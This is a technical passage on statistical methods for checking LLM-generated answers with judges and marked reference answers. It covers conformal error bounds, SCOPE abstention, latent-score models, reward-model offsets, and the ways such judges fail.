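A p-value limits the share of wrong answers that the rule accepts. People who use the accepted answers usually care about a different number, the share of accepted answers that are wrong. That share depends on the generator's error rate. Suppose a rule accepts 5% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones:

| Generator's error rate | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Right answers accepted, per 1,000 answers | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
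|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 280 | 5% |
| 66% | 33 | 136 | 20% |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 33% |

Lowering the share in the last row to 5% would mean accepting only about one in every 190 wrong answers. That requires at least 189 incorrect references, and probably more, because a stricter rule would also accept fewer right answers.

Jin and Candès applied conformal prediction to a real drug discovery dataset in which only 3% of the molecules were active against HIV. The method gives each molecule a set of possible labels that includes the true one with a chosen probability. When that probability was 90%, about four out of five molecules labelled only as active were inactive. Even at 99%, more than 35% of the molecules labelled only as active were inactive.

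The share of accepted answers that are wrong is harder to bound. Loosening the cut-off never reduces the number of wrong answers accepted, but it can raise or lower their share, depending on whether the next answer accepted is wrong or right. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points to another difficulty: the denominator, the number of accepted answers, is random.

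### Conformal Alignment

Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, bound this share for a batch of answers. Their method has six steps:

1. Mark the generator's answers to a set of reference questions as correct or incorrect.
2. Split these references at random into a training set and a calibration set.
3. Use the training set to fit a simple model, such as logistic regression, that predicts whether an answer is correct. Its inputs include the generator's confidence in its own answer and how similar 20 answers to the same question are.
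4. Score the calibration references and the targets with this model.
5. Calculate each target's p-value, counting all calibration references in the denominator.
6. Choose which targets to accept with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

For m targets and a permitted share α, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and accepts the first k targets. Here is an invented example with 99 calibration references, ten targets and a permitted share of 10%:

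| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Limit (0.10 × k/10) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The fourth p-value, 0.04, is the last one within its limit, so the procedure accepts the first four targets, even though the second is over its own limit. A p-value of 0.04 suggests that about 4% of all answers are wrong and score this high. Among ten targets, that is 0.4 wrong answers, or 10% of the four accepted.

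The procedure keeps the false discovery rate below 10%. This rate is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, averaged over batches, with a batch counting as 0 if the procedure accepts nothing. A single batch can exceed 10%, since one wrong answer among these four would be 25%. The targets' p-values are not independent because they share the same references, but Bates and colleagues, and Jin and Candès, prove that the bound still holds.

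Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 trivia questions, with 500 targets at a time and 500 repetitions. The false discovery rate stayed within the permitted share at every level from 5% to 95%. At 5%, the method accepted up to half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which was wrong no more than about 25% of the time, but almost none from OPT-13B, which was wrong about half the time. On chest X-ray reports, the false discovery rate also stayed within the permitted share, but the method accepted a smaller share of the right ones.

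Gui and colleagues conclude that a few hundred references are enough. With fewer, step 6 can force the procedure to accept either a large number of targets or none. The researchers used 30% of the references for calibration, so 100 references provide 30, and the smallest possible p-value is 1/31. With 500 targets and a permitted share of 5%, the procedure then has to accept at least 323 targets or none. The minimum falls to 67 with 500 references and 17 with 2,000. With only five calibration references, the procedure could never accept anything.

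The guarantee applies to correctness as defined by the marks. An answer to a trivia question was marked correct if it shared enough wording with a known answer (a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.3), so a wrong answer could be marked correct. An X-ray report was marked correct if at least 12 of 14 findings matched a radiologist's report, so it could differ on two findings and still be marked correct.

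### SCOPE: when a judge should abstain

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies a similar idea to the comparisons themselves. Its judge compares two responses to the same question and either picks one as better or abstains. The aim is to keep the share of wrong picks, meaning those that disagree with the benchmark's label, below a chosen limit.

The judge makes each comparison in both orders, and the program averages the two probabilities it gives response A. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.2 when A comes second, the average, p, is 0.55. The program calculates the entropy of this average, −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)], which is highest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when p is 0.95. At 0.55 it is 0.688, so the judge will almost certainly abstain. This method requires access to the judge's probabilities.

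The limit on entropy comes from a calibration set of labelled pairs. SCOPE takes the highest limit for which

(wrong picks accepted + 1) / (all picks accepted) ≤ α

With α at 10%, it can accept 10 picks if none is wrong, or 20 if one is wrong. The table shows some results for that setting, using 1,000 calibration pairs and averaged over 1,000 random splits. JudgeBench is the benchmark whose labels are based on correctness rather than preference.

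| Benchmark | Judge | Wrong picks without abstaining | Picks accepted | Wrong picks among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen2.5 7B | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama 3.1 70B | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen2.5 32B | 12.0% | 98.3% | 9.8% |
| JudgeBench | Qwen2.5 14B | 40.0% | 11.4% | 5.9% |

Badshah and colleagues also tested what happens when labels are wrong. After they flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen2.5 7B accepted only 5.9% of picks on MT-Bench, and 4.6% of those were wrong. Random mistakes made SCOPE accept fewer picks. Labels that are consistently too lenient would make it accept more, because they hide errors.

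Badshah and colleagues claim that exchangeability alone guarantees the error bound, but a simple case contradicts this. Suppose a judge is wrong 20% of the time and its entropy is unrelated to whether it is wrong. At any entropy cut-off, 20% of the accepted picks will be wrong, so SCOPE should always abstain. But about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), the judge will be right on all ten of the calibration pairs with the lowest entropy, which is enough to satisfy SCOPE's rule. SCOPE then accepts picks of which 20% are wrong, twice the promised 10%. The proof wrongly assumes that the cut-off works as well, on average, for a new pair as for the pairs used to choose it.

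Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows how large the problem can be. He studies the plain rule that accepts as much as possible while keeping the observed share of errors at or below α. The true share is then at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration cases and K is the furthest that the cut-off moves, in ranks, when one case is removed. If α is 10% and K averages 5, the extra term is 0.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 8.9 points with 100. K tends to be small when the scores rank right above wrong well, which may be why SCOPE kept to its limit in Badshah and colleagues' tests. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that some extra risk of this kind is generally unavoidable, although it shrinks as the calibration set grows.

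SCOPE can't certify by itself that a target answer is correct, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. It could remove doubtful comparisons before a vote such as Meta Ranking's, but it would need to be calibrated on comparisons between answers to different questions. Pairing ten correct references with ten incorrect ones gives 100 such comparisons but uses only 20 separate answers. Because these pairs share answers, they are not exchangeable with pairs that involve a new target.

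### A threshold on an absolute score

The obvious alternative is to ask the judge for an absolute score and use the same marked references to choose a threshold. Conformal Alignment already does something close to this. It scores each answer separately, and its p-values and Benjamini-Hochberg step amount to choosing a threshold. The difference lies in how each method estimates the share of wrong answers above the threshold. In the Benjamini-Hochberg example, three incorrect references score at least as high as the fourth target. Suppose 37 correct references do too:

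| Method | Estimated share of wrong answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain threshold | wrong references accepted / references accepted | 3/40 = 7.5% |
| SCOPE's rule | (wrong references accepted + 1) / references accepted | 4/40 = 10% |
| Conformal Alignment | (targets / (references + 1)) × (wrong references accepted + 1) / targets accepted | (10/100) × 4/4 = 10% |

The plain threshold tends to be too lenient, because choosing the loosest acceptable threshold favours one where the references happened to do well. In Badshah and colleagues' tests with a limit of 10%, 12.4% of the picks accepted by a plain threshold were wrong on MT-Bench with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, but on RewardBench it missed the limit by only 0.1 points with every judge. A safer way to use the same marks is to choose the threshold on half of the references and test it on the other half. If 59 references in the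 second half pass the threshold and all are correct, we can be 95% confident that at most 5% of accepted answers are wrong. If one of the passing references is wrong, 93 must pass for the same assurance.

Some published comparisons make simple thresholds look worse than they are. Gui and colleagues' baseline accepted an answer if the generator gave it a probability of at least 1 − α of being true, without using the marks. It let through too many wrong answers, as expected from an overconfident model. Badshah and colleagues' plain threshold used the labels but relied on the judge's probability from a single order, while SCOPE averaged both orders. SCOPE accepted 2.4 times as many picks as the plain threshold with Qwen2.5 7B on MT-Bench. SCOPE's rule is stricter, so on the same scores it could not have accepted more than the loosest plain threshold. The gain must therefore come mostly from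 the better score.

The marks and exchangeability provide the guarantee, and the quality of the score determines how many right answers get through. Comparisons are therefore worth making only if they rank answers better than absolute scores do. They may help most where absolute scores bunch together. Bunching reduced acceptance in Badshah and colleagues' test of Trust-or-Escalate, an earlier method whose confidence took only three values there. It accepted 17% to 23% of picks on MT-Bench, compared with 25% to 54% for SCOPE. Neither Conformal Alignment nor SCOPE compares answers to different questions. But in Shrivastava and colleagues' tests, ratings from such comparisons ranked answers better than directly stated confidence did for all five models. Using those ratings as the score in a conformal p-value should therefore let more right answers through with the same guarantee.

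## When a comparison reveals correctness

A judge can meet an error bound even if it ranks answers at random, but its comparisons are useful only if a high rank is evidence of correctness. A simple model of how a judge compares answers shows when this is the case and how accurate the verdicts can be.

### The latent-score model

The model assumes that the judge forms an impression of each answer, which acts as a noisy score, and prefers the answer with the higher score. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it in 1927. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give its formula alongside the Bradley-Terry one. If the scores of answers A and B vary normally around averages of μ_A and μ_B, with the same standard deviation σ, then

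P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / (σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The √2 is there because the difference between two noisy scores varies more than either score does. Replacing the normal distribution with a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, gives the Bradley-Terry model.

Signal detection theory applies the idea behind Thurstone's formula to two groups of answers, correct and incorrect, rather than to two particular answers. Each group's scores form a distribution, and the judge makes mistakes where the two distributions overlap.

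Under this model, rank tracks correctness if three conditions hold:

- Correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones, even when the answers belong to different questions.
- The marked references show where on the scale correct answers take over from incorrect ones.
- Nothing else that differs between answers, such as length, style or subject, affects the score more than correctness does.

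A ranking needs a boundary between right and wrong answers, as a method for training reasoning models shows. Group-Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question, scores them, and reinforces those that score above a baseline, the group's average. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that this can reinforce wrong answers. For example, if scores below 0 mean an answer is wrong and four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, their average is −1.75. The last answer is 0.75 above average, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. Garg and colleagues prevent this by never letting the baseline fall below a fixed threshold for correctness. With a threshold of 0, the last answer is 1 below the baseline and is not reinforced. They can give only rough guidance on where to put the threshold, because they designed the method for scores whose relation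 to correctness is uncertain. Reference answers already marked right or wrong can show how the scores relate to correctness.

### Why 76% of pairs becomes 69% of verdicts

Suppose half of the answers are correct, and the scores of correct and incorrect answers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Incorrect answers have an average score of 0, and correct answers have an average score of 1.

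When the judge compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, the correct answer scores 1 higher on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The judge ranks the correct answer higher whenever the difference is above 0, which is 0.71 standard deviations below the average. The pairwise accuracy is therefore Φ(0.71), or 76%.

The best cut-off for judging one answer by itself is 0.5, halfway between the two averages. A correct answer scores above it with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%, and an incorrect answer scores below it equally often, so the best possible verdicts from the same scores are right only 69% of the time. Judging the pair is easier because the judge has two scores and exactly one of the answers is correct.

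The table gives the same calculation for other generators and other distances between the averages. For each generator, it uses the cut-off that makes the fewest errors.

| Distance between averages, in standard deviations | Pairwise accuracy | Right verdicts if 50% of answers are correct | If 34% are correct | If 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 50% | 50% | 66% | 90% |
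| 0.5 | 64% | 60% | 67% | 90% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 92% | 84% | 85% | 93% |
| 3 | 98% | 93% | 94% | 97% |

How much a pairwise accuracy of 76% helps in judging correctness depends on how often the generator is right. If it is right 34% of the time, as LLaMA-2 was on the exam questions, the judge is seven percentage points more accurate than calling every answer incorrect. If it is right 90% of the time, the judge is only 0.1 points more accurate than calling every answer correct. Even then, the ranking helps in deciding which answers to check, because the lowest-scoring tenth contains about a third of the errors, roughly three times as many as a random tenth would.

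The gap between pairwise accuracy and verdict accuracy depends on the shape of the score distributions. Suppose a judge gives only two scores, high and low, and gives 76% of correct answers the high score and 76% of incorrect answers the low score. Its verdicts are right 76% of the time, and its pairwise accuracy is also 76% if ties count as half.

### What more references can and can't do

With more references, a program can place the cut-off more precisely. Suppose it puts the cut-off halfway between the average score of the correct references and that of the incorrect ones. In the balanced example, its verdicts are right 66% of the time on average with one reference of each kind, 67% with two of each, 68% with five of each, and 69% with an unlimited number. A rule that uses only wins and losses needs more references to get equally close to 69%.

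Adding more references cannot raise accuracy above 69%, because 31% of correct answers score below the best cut-off and 31% of incorrect answers score above it. Moving the cut-off would fix some of these errors but create at least as many new ones.

The comparisons are not independent votes, because they all use the same score for the target, and treating them as independent hides this ceiling. In the example, a correct target beats an incorrect reference 76% of the time and a correct one 50% of the time. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect references, a correct target wins 63% of its comparisons and an incorrect target loses 63%. If the votes were independent, a majority would be right 73% of the time with five references, 91% with 25 and more than 99% with 101. But a correct target loses to both of two incorrect references about 11% of the time, twice as often as it would if the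 votes were independent.

If the judge's impression of an answer varies from one comparison to the next, averaging over many comparisons can raise the ceiling by removing that variation. If this variation accounts for half of the variance in the example, removing all of it raises the ceiling from 69% to 76%. Averaging doesn't remove the other half, which comes from errors that persist across comparisons, such as a dislike of the target's style.

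References can also depend on one another. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) had language models answer the same set of questions many times and looked for questions that a model tended to get right or wrong together. Ali detected no such pattern in any of the 12 runs where every answer had its own random seed, but found one in all three runs where the questions shared a seed or a set of worked examples in the prompt. In one of those three, Llama-3-8B copied the answer letters from the examples. Five references that share a seed or a prompt may therefore give less information about where the boundary between right and wrong answers lies than five independent ones.

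Ali also shows how an irrelevant preference can look like knowledge. Llama-3.2-1B chose option A in 81% of its replies. It was accurate when A was correct, but when another option was correct it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. Checking such a model's reference answers against a key would mark many lucky guesses as correct. Asking each question four times, with the correct option in a different position each time, and marking the model correct only if it is right every time would reduce these. A model that guesses with a fixed letter preference would then pass at most one question in 256 on average.

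### Scores that compare only within a question

Correct answers may reliably beat incorrect answers to the same question but not incorrect answers to other questions. This is a particular risk with reward models, which developers train on people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. A reward model scores each response, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding 3 to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the training loss. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) note in *Reviving The Classics* that Bradley-Terry comparisons determine scores only up to a constant. If every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a formal result and warns against treating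 a reward model's scores as absolute measurements.

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answer to an economics question 5 and an incorrect one 4, and scores the correct answer to a law question 2 and an incorrect one 1. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but it scores the wrong economics answer above the right law answer, so no single cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

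The next table adds offsets to the balanced example, in which the averages are one standard deviation apart. The offsets are assumed to follow a normal distribution across questions and to be independent of whether the answers are correct.

| Standard deviation of the offsets | Same-question pairwise accuracy | Cross-question pairwise accuracy | Right verdicts with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
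| 0 | 76% | 76% | 69% |
| 1 | 76% | 69% | 64% |
| 2 | 76% | 62% | 59% |

Tests on answers to the same question can't detect the problem, because the first column of percentages stays the same. Offsets may also help explain why JudgeLM-7B was weak at Meta Ranking after training on answers to the same question.

Real offsets are sometimes meaningful, however. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) had six reward models score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30% for each model. People had rated the responses' helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the average rating was 2.83 for all responses and between 3.20 and 3.33 for those the models selected. They then removed the prompt's influence by subtracting from each score the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt. This left the order within each prompt unchanged, but the selected responses' average rating fell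 by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 also selected less helpful responses after the subtraction. The original scores had therefore contained useful information about which prompts had received good responses.

Helpfulness differs from correctness, but the result was similar on IFEval, an objective test in which a program checks whether a response follows instructions such as a word limit. The subtraction lowered the selected responses' pass rate on this test by 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points.

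In HelpSteer2, a later set of rated responses, the offsets did not reflect the human ratings. Differences between prompts explained an estimated 34% to 64% of the variance in the six models' scores, but almost none of the variance in people's ratings.

In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained versions of the same small model with and without information about each prompt's average rating. At the larger of two sizes, the version without this information correctly ranked 76.1% of pairs of responses to the same prompt, compared with 75.3% for the version with it. But the responses it selected across prompts had an average rating 0.12 points lower. A judge that is more accurate at comparing answers to the same question can therefore be worse at comparing answers to different questions.

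### The case for training on cross-question comparisons

One way to fix the offsets is to train a reward model on comparisons between responses to different prompts. If people consistently prefer the right answer to the law question over the wrong answer to the economics question, training has to put the two questions' scores on a common scale.

Sun and colleagues argue that the theory doesn't require both responses to answer the same prompt, and that comparing across prompts can produce more accurate labels. Responses to one prompt are often about equally good, which makes it hard to pick the better one. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more because average quality also varies between prompts. In one of their examples, where quality is normally distributed, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. Doubling the variance in quality raises this to 72.5%. Comparing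 across prompts has the same effect if average quality varies as much between prompts as the quality of individual responses varies within one.

The argument assumes that every response has a true value on one scale shared by all prompts, and that an annotator's accuracy depends only on how far apart two values are. Comparing an economics answer with a law answer would then be as easy as comparing two economics answers whose values are equally far apart. But comparing across prompts may be harder, because the annotator has to understand two questions and weigh different kinds of mistakes. In the example above, the advantage disappears if this makes the annotator's judgments 41% noisier.

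Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons with six base models and two datasets, using 40,000 comparisons in the main setting. Reward models trained on them were better at choosing among 500 responses to a new prompt. The benefit was largest when the two responses to each prompt were of similar quality, and small when one was much better. Shen and colleagues found that cross-prompt comparisons also usually improved learning when an algorithm chose which pairs to label.

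In both studies, however, another reward model simulated the annotator. It scored every response, and its labels came from the difference between two scores. The shared scale was therefore built into the experiments, so they can't show whether people or language models have one. Both studies also measured success by how well the new reward models ranked responses to the same prompt. Meta Ranking's results are more direct evidence about judging correctness, because its judges compared real answers to different questions.

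### When difficulty helps and when it misleads

A judge can do well at comparing answers to different questions by noticing which question is easier, without telling right answers from wrong ones. The test that hid GPT-4o's answers suggested this. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues give an extreme example in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026). A model answers two questions ten times each, getting the first right nine times and the second right once. A measure of certainty gives every answer to the first question a score of 1 and every answer to the second a score of 0. Across all 20 answers, the AUROC is 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, because all ten answers have the same score.

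They then measured how much this matters in practice. Five models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families answered 258 competition mathematics and graduate science questions many times. The researchers calculated certainty from the probabilities a model gave to possible next tokens as it wrote. Their main measure, the logit gap, is how far the most likely token leads the twentieth most likely, averaged over the response.

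| What the logit gap has to rank | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A correct answer above an incorrect answer to a different question | 80.1% |
| A correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question | 58.3% |
| A question that the model gets right more often above one that it gets right less often | 74.0% |

The first row is closest to what a judge does in Meta Ranking. The second shows that little of that success comes from telling correct answers from incorrect ones to the same question. A standard AUROC calculation would hide the difference between the two rows, since about 99% of the correct-incorrect pairs it compares are answers to different questions.

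Some of the advantage came from questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, which can't appear in the same-question test. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of the analysis using only questions with both right and wrong answers. On these questions, the success rate at ranking questions fell from 74.0% to 66.6%, while the rate at ranking answers to one question was 61.5% (this differs from the table because it weights every question equally). The remaining gap of 5.1 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from −0.7 to 11.2, so it could be due to chance. For two of the other three certainty measures, gaps of nearly eight points remained, and their intervals excluded zero.

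Other ways of estimating confidence depend less on difficulty. *Pinocchio* (2026) tests a method that reads a model's response and predicts whether it is correct. On questions with both right and wrong responses, the method ranked right responses above wrong ones with an average within-question AUROC of 0.726. A method that used only the question would score 0.5. Most of the signal remained when the question was hidden. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 among questions with identical difficulty scores. The paper's new method reached 0.79, but its lead over stated confidence shrank from 0.08 to 0.05 once difficulty was held constant. This control is weaker than comparing answers to one question, because questions with the same difficulty score can still differ in other ways.

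Difficulty is useful evidence for decisions about a question, such as how many responses to sample. Zhou and colleagues stopped sampling earlier on questions where the model seemed certain in the first 1,000 tokens of each response. This cut the number of generated tokens by 82%, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.7% to 78.4%.

Knowing how hard a question is helps in deciding whether to trust an answer to it. Suppose half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and the generator gets 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. A judge that accepts every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one is right 90% of the time without reading any answers. But it rejects every right answer to a hard question and accepts every wrong answer to an easy one.

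Reading an answer helps only if it provides enough evidence to outweigh the odds set by the question's difficulty. Suppose an answer to a hard question includes a check that is five times as likely to appear in a correct answer as in an incorrect one. The odds that the answer is correct rise from 1:9 to 5:9, or 36%, so the judge should still reject it. Equally strong evidence against an answer to an easy question lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:5, or 64%, so the judge should still accept it. These verdicts minimise total errors, but they are a poor choice for someone who wants to find the rare solution to a hard problem or a careless mistake in routine work.

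Difficulty distorts the comparison more when the target and reference questions differ in difficulty and the judge gives that difference too much weight. A correct answer to a hard question may then lose to a wrong reference answer to an easy one, which Meta Ranking counts as strong evidence that the target is wrong. Likewise, a wrong answer to an easy question may beat a correct reference answer to a hard one, which counts as strong evidence that the target is right. The judge may also misestimate how hard a question is for the generator. For example, a small judge may rate a question as hard even though a larger generator nearly always answers it correctly.

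Using reference answers to questions about as hard as the target's reduces this problem, because the judge then has to choose based on the answers themselves. The generator's past accuracy on similar questions can still set the starting odds that the target answer is correct, so that difficulty is counted once, by a known amount, rather than affecting every comparison by an unknown amount.

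## How the method fails and how to notice

The comparisons produce a verdict even when the judge is guessing, so the only way to spot a failure is to check the verdicts on answers already marked right or wrong.

### The judge doesn't know the subject

Krumdick and colleagues measured how much a judge's own knowledge matters. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions for the study, spending about an hour on each question and its answer. The researchers added 40 questions from MT-Bench. In one task, the judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table gives each judge's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa). "Own answer" means the judge answered the question first and then used its answer as the reference.

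| Judge | Questions it could answer, no reference | Questions it couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, own answer as reference | Couldn't answer, human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

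On questions the judges couldn't answer, a human-written reference restored most of their agreement with the experts, so the judges mainly lacked the right answer, though such questions are probably harder in other ways too. Using the judges' own answers as references never helped. When the judges graded single answers, Qwen 2.5 7B with a human-written reference agreed with the experts more closely (0.63) than GPT-4o without one (0.47).

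References from other questions can't fill this gap in the same way. The judge can't work out from a marked answer about price elasticity whether "regressor" is another name for the dependent variable. Meta Ranking also doesn't show the judge the marks, so the judge can't use them to identify which reference answers are right. A reference adds knowledge only if it contains a fact or formula that the target also needs.

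Krumdick and colleagues tried reference answers from other, randomly chosen questions. On questions that the judge couldn't answer, kappa was 0.09 with these references and 0.22 with none, a difference that could be due to chance. But the prompt presented each reference as the right answer to the question being judged, so the experiment tested the effect of a useless answer key rather than of comparing answers across questions.

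Liu and colleagues nevertheless claim that weak models can judge well with Meta Ranking, and their results partly support this. The table gives their micro precision scores.

| Generator | Language | Share of its answers that are right | Phi-2 as judge | GPT-3.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | English | 34% | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | English | 45% | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| ChatGLM-2 | Chinese | 50% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
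| Yi | Chinese | 62% | 0.52 | 0.73 |

Phi-2 answered only 22% of the English questions correctly and GPT-3.5 53%, yet Phi-2 judged LLaMA-2's answers almost as well. (Guessing among four options would give 25%, so some of Phi-2's failures may have been replies in the wrong format.) The gap between the judges was six points for the next two generators and 21 for Yi, the most accurate one. If micro precision equals accuracy here, a judge that called all of Yi's answers correct would have scored 0.62, ten points more than Phi-2. Phi-2 was therefore good enough to judge a weak generator's answers in English, but not a stronger generator's in Chinese.

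The references probably gave Phi-2 a cut-off between correct and incorrect answers rather than new knowledge. When Liu and colleagues asked it directly whether LLaMA-2's answers were correct, it scored less than half of 0.77. If the measure is accuracy, marking every answer correct would score 0.34, so Phi-2 may have marked nearly every answer correct while still being able to tell better answers from worse ones.

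Other evidence links judging more closely to solving. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) collected hard questions to which GPT-4o had given both right and wrong answers, and had judges pick the right answer from each pair. GPT-4o picked it in 57% of pairs and solved 55% of the questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures were 64% and 65%. The link was looser within subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75% and 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% and 74%).

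Training can help a small judge. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B got 62% on the same pairs, compared with 41% for Llama 3.1 8B itself. But part of this gain comes from how verdicts were counted. Tan and colleagues counted a verdict as wrong if it changed when the answers swapped places, so a judge that guessed at random each time would get 25%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so swapping them doesn't change its verdict, and random scores would get 50%.

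Much stronger judges now exist, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but small models still have large gaps in their knowledge. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. Most of the facts came from rarely seen web pages. Kimi K3, the best model, gave a wrong answer or no documented one on 2% of questions, compared with 42% for Qwen3.5 9B and 81% for Qwen3.5 2B. Kimi K3 gave both documented answers only 52% of the time. The study tested recall, not judging, but a judge that knows only one of two dates may reject an answer that gives the other.

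One way to detect missing knowledge is to have the judge answer the reference questions itself, then compare its pairwise accuracy on pairs where it got both questions right with its accuracy on the rest. A judge that can answer 60% of the questions will get both right in only about 36% of pairs. If accuracy on the other pairs falls to around 50%, which is no better than guessing, the remedies are to use a judge that can answer questions on the subject, add a textbook or other source to the prompt, or have a person do the judging. For a new question, nobody can check the judge's answer, but if it gives a different answer each time it is asked, it probably lacks the knowledge.

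### Correct answers are scarce

A judge can also fail on questions that the generator rarely gets right. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V4-Flash answer each of 15,336 exam and reasoning questions at least 16 times. The same model then ranked the answers to each question, eight at a time, using their explanations but without seeing which options they chose.

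In the group of questions with the lowest availability (the share of answers that were right), the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. Its pairwise accuracy rose steeply as availability increased, reaching half of its total rise above 50% by the point where 14.7% of answers were right.

The judge's accuracy rose with availability even when Ji and colleagues showed it exactly two right and six wrong answers to each of 12,184 questions, with a halfway point of 12.2%. Seeing more right answers among the eight therefore doesn't fully explain the rise. Questions that produce few right answers also tend to produce right and wrong explanations that are hard to tell apart.

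Lucky guesses may explain part of the pattern. Many of the questions had up to ten options, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time, which is close to the halfway point. The generator was also prompted to consider a different option on each attempt. A right answer reached by luck may come with a poor explanation, which gives the judge a good reason to rank the answer low. But luck can't explain all of it, because the halfway point was even higher, at 36.9%, on open-answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where there were no options to guess from.

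A good average can hide the problem. Ji and colleagues had DeepSeek rank Mimo v2.5's answers to 12,477 questions, once with the model's internal reasoning on and once with it off. Average pairwise accuracy was 84.9% in both cases. With reasoning off, accuracy hardly varied with availability, but with reasoning on it rose steeply, so the judge was unreliable on low-availability questions despite the same average.

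Absolute grading has a similar weakness. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models grade one another's answers to questions from 12 benchmarks. The judges accepted right answers more often on easy questions than on hard ones, but how often they rejected wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. The extra mistakes on hard questions were therefore mostly rejections of right answers.

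Ji and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so their percentages don't apply to Meta Ranking. But a rare right answer to a hard question will probably also tend to lose to references from other questions, however many references are used.

Pairwise accuracy near or below 50% among answers to hard questions is a sign that the method is failing. On such questions the program should give no verdict, or pass the answer to a person. Alternatively, the generator can answer the target's question several times, and the program can combine the judge's ranking with a vote. Ji and colleagues tested this on sets of eight answers. In one version, the top-ranked answer gets 8² = 64 points, the next 7² = 49, and so on down to 1, and answers that choose the same option pool their points. If the right option is in first and second place, it gets 113 points. A wrong option in fourth to seventh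 place gets 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 54, so the right option wins despite being outnumbered four to two.

Simple voting chose the right option for 63.8% of the sets, the judge's top-ranked answer was right for 69.0%, and the best combinations reached about 70.9%. The gain over voting came from questions where right answers were in the minority. When right answers made up more than 62.5% of the generator's answers, but not all of them, taking the top-ranked answer was 3.2 points worse than voting. Neither method can choose the right answer if the generator never produces it.

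### The references no longer match the targets

The reference answers set the standard for a target, and that standard can become wrong when the targets change. Liu and colleagues assume in their two-model system that references and targets come from the same distribution. That assumption is most likely to fail when a new model generates the targets. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that judges rejected wrong answers much less often when a stronger model had written them, and accepted right answers only slightly more often. Wrong references from an older model are then too easy for the new model's wrong answers to outrank.

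Suppose the judge's scores for the old model's wrong answers average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a cut-off of 1.64 lets through 5% of them. If the new model's wrong answers average 0.5, the same cut-off lets through about 13%.

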